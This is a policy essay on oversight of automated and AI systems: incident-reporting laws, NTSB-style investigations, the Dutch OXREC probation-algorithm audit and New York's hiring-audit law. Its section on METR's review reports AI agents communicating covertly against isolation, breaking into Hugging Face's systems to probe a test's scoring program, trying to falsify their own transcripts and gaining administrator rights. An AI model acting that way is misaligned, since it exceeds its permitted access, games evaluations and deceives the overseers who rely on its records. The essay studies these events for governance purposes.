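The hypothetical benefits agency, which wrongly stops 200 payments a month, uses a program that follows rules people wrote. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute such rules, so Robodebt, Horizon and Michigan's MiDAS would probably fall outside the Act too. A reporting law that applies only to AI also gives an agency a reason to argue that its software isn't AI.

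Suppose the agency uses a learned system that makes the same mistake. The system would count as high-risk, but one claimant who misses one payment has hardly suffered serious harm to health or property. The mistake would therefore be reportable only under the clause on fundamental rights. That clause would fairly clearly apply if the system discriminated against an ethnic group. Whether it covers a wage counted twice is debatable, and the provider makes the first judgement. The American laws in the table would not apply.

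The answer may also depend on whether the 200 decisions count as one incident, which looks serious, or as 200 incidents, perhaps none of which does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act, which found that neither law adds up related incidents that are individually below the threshold or requires reports of near misses. Article 73's two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" comes closest to counting such incidents together, because it concerns harm to people's collective interests. But that term covers only breaches of EU law that reach across several member states, so a fault in one country's benefits system would not qualify.

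Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. They are mainly worried about AI systems that react to one another, such as pricing programs whose reactions to each other raise prices. The assumption also leaves out a single system that makes the same small mistake thousands of times.

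A rule could instead count corrections that have the same cause. Suppose that caseworkers promptly correct one in ten of the agency's wrong stops and choose the cause of each from a list of 200. The doubled wages would then produce 20 corrections a month. If ten corrections with one cause in a month triggered a report, the regulator would hear of the fault around the middle of March, when it had affected about 100 people, compared with 1,000 by the end of July in the original example. If each cause on the list normally accounts for two corrections a month, chance would trigger a false report only about once in nine years. Nobody would have to decide whether any single mistake was serious. But the rule would fail if caseworkers picked "other" to save time, or if nobody corrected the decisions at all.

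### How many reports arrive, and what they contain

Most countries have no AI incident reports to study. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found that in May 2026 only the EU and California had passed laws on AI-specific incident reporting. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and judged that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

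Medical devices give a better idea of what to expect, because American manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions for decades, and some of their devices now contain AI. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices with machine learning. They judged that the AI might have played a part in 108 of the events, or 25%. In another 148, or 34%, the manufacturer had complied by sending a report, but it contained too little information to tell whether the AI had played a part, which is the first thing an overseer of AI would ask.

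Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a few products accounted for nearly all the reports about AI-enabled devices. The other devices may have been very safe, or nobody may have noticed their errors. The reporting form was designed for devices that break and has no natural place to report a program whose accuracy declines because its patients differ from those in its training data.

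Some reports also arrive late. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined more than four million reports on devices of all kinds. Manufacturers generally had 30 days to report, and 71% of the reports arrived in that time. About 9% took more than six months. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. Tesla's 123 late crash reports are therefore less unusual than they look, although its deadlines were much shorter.

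These figures cover only the incidents that somebody reported. Estimating how many went unreported requires an independent count of events. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies with such a count. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The inspector general of the US health department, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), compared patients' files with hospitals' internal reports. Staff had not reported 86% of the harmful events, mostly because they did not regard them as reportable. Neither figure concerns AI, and fewer incidents should go unreported when a robotaxi records its own collisions. A benefits office, where caseworkers have to notice a mistake and decide it matters, is probably more like the hospitals.

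Crash reports under the Standing General Order are public, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Someone looking for a systematic fault needs these most. Outsiders could analyse the causes of Waymo's crashes but not those of Tesla's robotaxis, because of Tesla's redactions. NHTSA receives the full reports, but outsiders often find what a regulator overlooks, and it is very hard for them to link crashes to an update without the software version. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

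### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

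The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works this way and receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and air traffic controllers, read the reports, call the reporter if something is unclear, and send warnings about urgent hazards. They remove names before anyone else sees the reports. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can use it later as proof of having filed a report.

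A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and pilots with a recent record of violations can't use it. Pilots who make an honest mistake therefore lose very little by reporting it.

The reports show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, because pilots choose what to send and may send more when they need protection. NASA warns users of its database about this.

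The success of aviation's reporting system depends largely on who holds the information. A pilot who misread a chart may be the only person who knows why. A robotaxi company already has camera images and logs that a regulator can order it to hand over, so an offer of immunity would reward the company for records it could be forced to produce. The aviation model is better suited to the people who work with an AI system. The remote worker who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals could explain what the screen had shown. A caseworker who corrects a doubled wage before a payment stops has seen a near miss that may not appear in any log. Both might hesitate to tell their employer, and a confidential channel run by a body outside the company and the regulator would let them report the problem elsewhere.

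### Whether to require more reports

Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute over which incidents should have to be reported. The EU AI Act covers only serious incidents, whereas Dixon and Frase, in work for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue for reports of all incidents and near misses. The argument for a wider duty is that some harms, such as the benefits errors, look trivial individually but are severe in total. A company that assesses the seriousness of its own incidents also has a motive to understate it.

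The argument against these rules is that the reports take time to write and read. If robotaxis had to report hard braking and each braked hard once every 200 miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would send 10,000 such reports a week. Penalties for failing to report can add unnecessary reports. When European data-protection law began to require notice of serious data breaches within 72 hours, Britain's regulator received about 500 calls a week. In September 2018 its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that about a third of the callers decided after talking to his staff that their breach did not have to be reported.

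Regulators can let companies report minor events as totals, but this can hide faults if the reports are not published. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let medical device manufacturers submit summary reports of known problems, which did not go into its public database. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (Jewett, 2019) reported that in 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. Surgeons who checked the public figures had good reason to think the staplers were safe. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data.

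The stapler case is a good argument against hiding totals, but public totals would have revealed the problem without anyone having to read 10,000 reports. For public services, the most practical arrangement is probably to require a full report within days for anything that injures someone or breaks a specified safety rule, and a monthly table of corrected decisions or minor events that also lists the software version and how much the system was used. Most of the table could come from the operator's existing records. It would miss whatever those records miss, so an overseer would still need to sample cases.

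### Whether to protect those who report

CIRCIA protects those who report incidents. A government body may not base enforcement on information obtained solely through a report, the public cannot obtain reports under freedom-of-information law, and courts may not admit them as evidence. California also exempts reports under SB 53 from its public-records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries.

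Supporters of keeping incident reports out of lawsuits argue that a company expecting its report to be used against it will have lawyers write the report, and that the lawyers will leave out whatever they can. Cruise's staff had good reason to fear the consequences of reporting that their car had dragged a woman, and they left the dragging out of two written reports. Critics answer that a company might disclose a fault early, keep its cars on the road and then tell injured people that they cannot use the report in court.

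CIRCIA answers part of this objection by protecting the report but not the underlying facts, so injured people can still obtain the logs and messages that existed before anyone wrote to the government. This helps only if those records survive and people know what to ask for. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs were told for more than a year that Tesla had no such file. Protection also should not cover false reports, because prosecutors could not have charged Cruise without a penalty for them.

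How much immunity would increase reporting depends on why people don't report. If they are afraid, immunity should help, as it did with pilots. In the American hospitals, staff didn't report most of the missing events because they didn't think those events counted, and immunity would not have changed that. Clearer rules about what to report, along with training, would probably have helped more.

Fines have a similar limit. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine cannot exceed 0.2% of revenue. If such a company thought it had a one in five chance of being caught, the expected fine for hiding an incident would be at most $200,000, far less than many companies would pay to avoid bad publicity. Cruise paid $2 million in federal fines, but losing its permit took its driverless cars off California's roads about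 three weeks after the crash. For an operator that needs a licence or a government contract, the threat of losing it is probably a stronger reason to report than any fine in the table.

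## Independent investigations and audits

An incident report gives an overseer the company's version of events. To check it, somebody must examine the evidence, either after something goes wrong (an investigation) or on a planned schedule (an audit). Few of the people who do this are completely independent. Cruise, for example, hired the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct. The value of an investigation or audit therefore depends on who appoints and pays the people doing it, what access the law or a contract guarantees them, who controls publication, and what happens after a bad finding.

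### How the NTSB investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is examining Waymo's school-bus violations, is the usual model for an independent investigator. Congress funds it, and the Senate must approve its five members. It chooses which road accidents to investigate. Federal law lets its staff enter an accident site and inspect any related record, process or facility. It can also subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

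No agency employs specialists in every product, so the NTSB makes the company a "party" to the investigation. The company's engineers join working groups under an NTSB investigator, help interpret the data and point out factual errors. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages may not take part. The parties can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board decides the probable cause.

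Parties to a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation may not release evidence without permission. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published details early. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The NTSB could still demand Tesla's data.

A party to an investigation may steer the investigators towards an explanation that suits it. In an air accident, the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union usually all take part, and each has a reason to challenge the others. Waymo builds, owns and runs its cars, so no other company can contradict it. The Austin school district could contradict Waymo on some points because it has its own recordings.

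The NTSB cannot fine anyone or order a recall. Courts may not admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they may admit the facts its staff collect. These limits should make witnesses more willing to talk, but they also mean that nobody has to follow the board's advice. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists six recommendations on automated vehicles, the oldest from 2015, for which the NTSB rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. In one of them, made after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies that test automated cars on public roads to submit safety self-assessments.

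Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expects a preliminary report within 30 days of the start of an investigation and a final one after 12 to 24 months. That is slow for software. Even a 12-month investigation of the January 2026 Austin incident with the remote worker would not have finished by November, when NHTSA asked whether Waymo's fix had worked. But the preliminary report had already revealed the worker's wrong answer. Koopman also argues that the final report will be useful even if Waymo repairs its cars first, because other companies will learn lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep to itself.

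### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July 2026, no body like the US National Transportation Safety Board had a duty to investigate. OpenAI agreed to a review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The review is a good example of what an outside investigator can achieve by invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the review's terms in unusual detail.

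| | NTSB | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there will be an investigation | The NTSB | OpenAI and METR, by agreement on 29 July 2026 |
| Who pays | Congress | METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Access | Inspection and subpoena | Whatever OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Publication | The NTSB decides | METR wrote the report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information |
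| After a bad finding | Recommendations, with a public record of the responses | No agreed consequence |
| Time to the main report | 12 to 24 months | Four weeks |

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

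OpenAI's first selection contained only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out in their drafts that this was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. To check the new set for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for each sender's transcript. They concluded they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The method is sound, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

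About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Their reasoning suggests that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents joined the break-in even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment, and some looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious falsifications. They could not rule out better ones, and by the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights on a system that ran it.

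Three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had. They would have done better to also use a model that had taken no part in the incident, at least to repeat the most important analyses.

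OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the review's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the confidential version had more than 100. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but METR at least had to make the statement under its own name.

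Wijk and colleagues admit that they considered how a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The agreement also excluded several of the questions that matter most for a systematic fault: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the planned repairs would help. The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for broader investigations that would cover some of these questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such investigations would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months.

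### Whether AI needs its own accident investigator

Under METR's model, the company decides whether an investigation takes place. One reader criticised OpenAI's terms in a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The reader proposed that the law require AI companies to accept investigators with the NTSB's access and editorial independence after a severe enough incident.

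The best argument for an independent investigator with legal powers is that it could secure evidence. Investigators keep the wreckage after a plane crash, but after an AI incident the company can delete the faulty version or restrict access to it, as OpenAI did with its model. The investigator could order the company to preserve the model and run it again under controlled conditions. It could also write a harsh report without risking its access to other companies, because it wouldn't need their permission to investigate.

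The case for one agency that covers all AI is weaker. Investigating a robotaxi requires knowledge of brakes and traffic law, which the NTSB already has, while investigating a benefits program requires knowledge of welfare law. Britain has taken a narrower approach by planning inspectors specifically for automated vehicles. A small group of AI specialists could help existing investigators and lead only in cases that have none, such as the Hugging Face incident. This would probably be cheaper than a single agency and would avoid disputes over who is in charge.

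As with reporting rules, a severity threshold would have to add small harms together, or a program that wrongly stopped 1,000 people's benefits would never qualify for investigation. Speed also matters, because a final report published after two years may describe a model that nobody uses any more. METR's four-week timeframe and the NTSB's 30-day preliminary report suggest that investigators could sensibly publish the basic facts after a month and the causes later.

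### An audit step by step: the Dutch probation service

An investigation needs an event to prompt it, but an audit can find faults without one. In the Netherlands, auditors read a program's code and found a fault that had gone unnoticed for seven years. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), by the Dutch justice inspectorate, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, describes the audit, which ran from January to October 2025.

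The three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. When the inspectorate asked which algorithms they used, they listed seven. It examined the four that predict reoffending, because staff have to use them and the results reach the courts.

The most important of these is OXREC, which Oxford University developed. It uses 13 characteristics, such as age, previous violence and drug use, to estimate the probability that someone will reoffend within one or two years. For offences of any kind, a probability below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium, and above 50% as high. The probation service uses OXREC about 43,500 times a year.

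OXREC uses a formula whose weights came from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act, while the probation service had concluded that it was not AI. It is far simpler than a language model, and an auditor can calculate its result by hand.

The inspectorate took its criteria from its own published framework, which covers human control, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, discrimination and management. Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for an auditor to be lenient with a particular organisation, or to look only for what it expects to find.

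The auditors obtained the source code, design documents, change history and staff training material. They interviewed managers, programmers and the people who used the tool. They also spoke to outsiders, including Gijs van Dijck, a professor who had warned in 2020 that OXREC might lead to ethnic profiling.

The auditors compared the code with the scientific papers on OXREC and found three errors. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison, so the tool rated prisoners' risk too low and other people's too high. They had also entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. Finally, the software treated anyone imprisoned for less than six months as not in prison. For those people, this error cancelled out the swap, so they received the right formula but would have received the wrong one if only the swap had been corrected.

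The change history showed that all three errors dated from OXREC's introduction in 2018. A change history is good evidence only if nobody can rewrite it, which is a reason to make logs tamper-evident.

The probation service had also left out two characteristics from the original tool. It had no data on serious mental illness, so OXREC treated everybody as free of it and underestimated the risk for people with psychosis. The service omitted migration background to avoid discrimination, but it did not recalculate the remaining weights. Instead, it gave every person 30.75% of the extra risk that the formula assigns to migrants, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants.

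To measure the combined effect, the auditors generated all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs and ran the calculation twice for each, once as the developers had intended and once as the probation service had programmed it.

| Type of reoffending | Same risk category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent offence | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

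The inspectorate concluded from a simulation that the tool would have given a different category in about 21% of cases if the probation service had applied it correctly. Its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), described this as about a quarter of the recommendations. The simulation supports neither statement, because it gave equal weight to every combination of inputs, including many that hardly ever occur in real people.

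The error rate among real people can differ widely from the error rate across combinations. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the category is wrong for 35% of one half of the combinations and 7% of the other half, which averages 21%. If 90% of real people belong to the second half, the category is wrong for only about 10% of people. If 90% belong to the first half, it is wrong for about 32%. The auditors could have settled the question by recalculating a random sample of real cases.

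A category marked "correct" in the table could still be a wrong prediction. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system gets it wrong 20% of the time, but that figure comes from the simulation, which did not check whether anyone reoffended. An earlier study did check, using data on 15,401 Dutch people. The chance that OXREC gave a random reoffender a higher score than a random non-reoffender was 68%, compared with 75% in Sweden and 50% for guessing. The tool would therefore have made many wrong predictions even if the probation service had programmed it perfectly.

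The probation service commissioned that study from the tool's developers before introducing OXREC. The study tested the formula, but nobody then properly tested whether the software used it, which explains how the fault could go undetected for so long. The swap changed nearly every result, so a programmer who had worked out a few cases by hand would almost certainly have noticed it.

The auditors found that staff reached the same risk level as the tools in about 80% of cases. This doesn't prove that staff copied the tools, since the two might have agreed anyway. But an internal podcast had told staff that their judgement without OXREC was no better than tossing a coin, and their training did not adequately explain when the result was unreliable. A fairer test would have staff write down their own assessment before seeing the tool's.

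In July 2025, the inspectorate told the probation organisations' boards about its first findings. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's reply, states that the probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, but not whether the service also changed the six-month rule. The service stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026, the day the government sent the audit to parliament. At the usual rate, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 times in the roughly seven months after the first warning.

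The ministry said the pause was delayed because pausing responsibly required preparation. It plans to bring OXREC back after improvements and promised parliament an update in the autumn. The inspectorate had called a quick repair or a temporary stop logical, but it did not order a stop, which the probation service had told it would be very disruptive.

If the inputs survive, the probation service can recalculate each score and identify the people whose category was wrong. The human judgements behind the advice to courts cannot be reconstructed, so the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid argues that nobody can now establish whether the errors changed that advice. According to DutchNews.nl, the service's director told the programme Nieuwsuur that she thought it very unlikely that anyone had received a longer sentence or left prison too early because of the errors. She had little basis for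 this claim without a list of the people whose category was wrong.

The inspectorate is part of the justice ministry, which is also responsible for probation, so it is less independent than the NTSB. The report was still blunt. Access to the code made more difference here than formal independence from the ministry would have, because even a fully independent auditor would have found nothing wrong in the programming if they had seen only OXREC's published formula.

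### The Netherlands Court of Audit's earlier reviews

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which reports directly to parliament, tested nine government algorithms in 2022 against a framework it had developed with government organisations the year before. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three met all the basic requirements and six did not. Some were simple, such as a program that matches traffic fines to addresses. The auditors chose the nine algorithms partly for their risk and impact, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all government algorithms were faulty.

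Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for identity data had bought an algorithm that checks passport photographs, but could not itself verify that the algorithm judged them correctly, which could lead to discrimination. It also had no agreement with the supplier about who was responsible for what. An agency in that position can hardly help an overseer find a fault, because the supplier holds the evidence.

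The minister for digitisation responded to the audit by promising immediate action, but the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the replies of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The auditors also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

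For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. It found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems and had entered only 5% in the public register. Organisations also had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, so auditors who use these classifications to choose which systems to examine may miss those that most need auditing.

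### New York's audit of an audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers who use it must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish the results. Most of these employers are private companies, but the law also covers city agencies. The state has audited how well the city enforces the law.

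In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), city officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of the 17 may be lawful, but such a large difference means that the city's count was an unreliable measure of compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

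The department had the most trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Job applicants could not help much because they often didn't know that software had screened them. The state made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

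An earlier study, described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, found similar problems. It examined 267 employers and found audits from only 14, though some of the others may not have used such software. Most of the published audits showed no bias above the usual American threshold, but the researchers suspected that employers published good results and withheld bad ones. An employer's lawyers may advise that ignoring the law is safer than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. If employers commonly withhold bad results, a high share of favourable audits is weak evidence that the software is fair.

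The published audits also cover only bias by race and sex, as *Null Compliance* (2024) explains. They compare how people in different groups fare, but don't measure whether the software picks good employees. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and describe extensive difficulty locating them and extracting the figures.

New York State's auditors later examined the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that they had criticized the city for relying on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. If an agency forgets a system or doesn't regard it as AI, auditors won't see it.

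An agency that accepts a recommendation may not carry it out. The New York City Comptroller made 134 recommendations on all subjects in the 2024 financial year, and agencies agreed to carry out 74% of them fully and another 10% partly. The comptroller publicly tracks what happens to the recommendations. This takes little effort and puts pressure on agencies, and other auditors could do the same.

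### Which audits the law requires

The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems audit themselves, including those whose AI helps to run critical infrastructure. Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before a system goes on the market. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside body, through a procedure called "internal control". These uses include safety components of road traffic, important digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity (point 2), as well as decisions about public benefits (point 5). The provider checks its own documentation and quality management against the Act and signs a declaration that they comply. Among the Annex III uses, only the biometric systems in point 1 may need an outside assessor. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the rules for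 those products.

National authorities can still check a system after its provider has judged it compliant. They can demand the provider's documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. But they would have to choose which systems to examine, and if a provider wrongly believed its system complied, the mistake would go uncorrected until they examined that system.

Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that laws such as the AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying a method or benchmark. Two honest auditors can then test the same system differently and reach different conclusions. Agarwal and Nene want standards bodies to set test procedures that anyone can repeat.

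American proposals and pledges go further in some respects, but most of them bind nobody.

| Measure | What it provides for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | Self-assessment for most high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure and benefits | Binding, from December 2027 for these uses |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audits of hiring software | Binding since July 2023 |
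| California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | A state register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct | A bill, binding only if enacted |
| California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Private bodies, approved by the state, that certify AI developers | A bill; certification would be voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at six technology companies | Voluntary |
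| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary pledges |

In California, AB 1405 would make it easier to find out who audits AI and to complain about bad auditors. SB 813 would give developers that obtain a certificate some protection in lawsuits over harm. That might persuade companies to submit to audits, but it would also make careless certification more harmful, because injured people would find it harder to win compensation. The certifying bodies would also compete for developers' business, and the least demanding might attract the most customers.

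The Associated Press reported the White House accord in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators the same month, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company year-round could notice near misses that a short-term visitor would not hear about. They may also grow close to the people they check, and a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation. Such a pledge would be worth much more if a contract let the evaluators choose their own questions and publish without the company's consent.

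### Cost and trade secrets

The cost of an outside audit, which critics object is high, has to be weighed against the number of people affected. METR's review used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, not counting people's time. If an audit of OXREC cost €500,000, a deliberately high hypothetical figure, that would come to about €11.50 for each use of the tool in one year. The same audit of a program that decides 500 cases a year would cost €1,000 per case. A small agency could instead have someone check a random sample of decisions and calculate a few cases by hand, which would have been enough even for the probation service.

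Companies also fear that auditors will expose their trade secrets. The usual answer is to separate what an auditor may see from what it may publish. METR read unedited transcripts on OpenAI's premises and published only part of them. The drawback was that OpenAI had the final say over what was secret. American law requires the NTSB to protect trade secrets, but lets it publish them when public safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to comment. An audit law could give the regulator the same power and require the company to justify each deletion to the regulator instead of to the auditor it has hired.

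Public services have fewer commercial secrets to protect. OXREC's formula, for example, was public, and its errors had no commercial value. An agency that buys a system can also require access for auditors in the contract, which is much easier to arrange before signing than after something has gone wrong.

### Scarce auditors and false assurance

Few people can examine a modern AI system, and AI companies often pay them better than public bodies do. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in verification and compliance than in setting up institutions. If a law suddenly required thousands of audits, much of the work would go to firms with little experience, and some would sell certificates after only a quick check. Lawmakers could first require audits of the systems that affect the most people, then extend the requirement as the number of auditors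 grows.

Many faults don't take rare skills to find. Anyone who compared the code with a scientific paper could have seen the swapped formulas, and caseworkers with payslips could have recognised Robodebt's false debts. Specialists are harder to replace when a fault lies in what a model has learned. AI can speed up their work, but METR's experience suggests that people should check the AI's conclusions against a sample of the raw material.

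A favourable audit can be worse than none if it gives false assurance. Before Robodebt ended, ministers and officials cited an ombudsman's report to defend it. A company could likewise cite a narrow bias audit in response to complaints about something the auditor never tested. To avoid misleading people, an audit certificate would need to state the software version, the criteria, the cases tested and the important questions left open.

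An audit should expire, and a yearly one is too infrequent for software that changes several times a year. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced its school-bus fault, so an audit from July would have been out of date within weeks. The operator could rerun the auditor's tests before each release and give the results to the regulator. The auditor could keep some test cases secret so that nobody can tune the software to pass them.

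## Telling the public and the people affected

The European and American reporting rules require companies to report faults to an authority but not to the people affected, who may therefore hear nothing. A woman whose benefit stopped may not know that a program decided her case, let alone that it made the same mistake in 1,000 others, so she may well assume the error was hers. Appeal periods usually run from the decision letter, so people can lose their right to appeal while the agency says nothing about the fault, as many did in Michigan.

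### What a notice has to contain

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency posts this on its website after repairing its program:

> Some customers recently experienced payment issues because of a technical error. We have resolved the issue and apologise for any inconvenience.

A claimant cannot tell from this whether she is one of the customers, and a reporter cannot tell whether there were three or 3,000. A useful notice answers the questions in the table.

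| What the notice states | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The period and the number of cases | Judge the scale, and rule themselves in or out |
| What the system did, as the affected person would have seen it | Recognise their own case |
| The cause, as far as the operator knows it | Check other services that use the same software |
| When the operator learned of the fault | Judge whether it acted promptly |
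| The fix and its date | Know which later decisions to trust |
| The evidence that the fix works | Test the claim |
| How to get a correction | Act, or know that they need not |

A version that meets this standard, dated 7 September, might read:

> Between 1 March and 31 July, we wrongly stopped payments to 1,000 people. If your employer corrected a wage return, our computer program added the new figure to the old one, so you appeared to earn about twice as much as you did. An update we installed on 1 March caused this. One of our analysts noticed it on 9 July, and we installed a corrected program on 1 August. During August, our staff checked all 200 claims in which an employer had corrected a return, and the program had used the right wage in every one. We do not yet know why our tests missed the fault, and we will publish what we find by 30 November. We will pay back what you lost by 30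 September, and you do not need to apply. If you lost a payment in these months and have not heard from us by 15 October, you can call us or visit any office. You can still appeal, even if the deadline in your decision letter has passed.

The agency's lawyers would probably want to delete the date in July, because it shows that the agency let the program run for another 23 days after the analyst noticed the fault. About 150 more people lost a payment in that time. The agency also has to write to each of the 1,000 people, because those who don't suspect an error have no reason to look at its website.

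### How Dutch parents came under suspicion

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked some of the claims later. In what became the childcare-benefits affair, it demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had made a small mistake or none.

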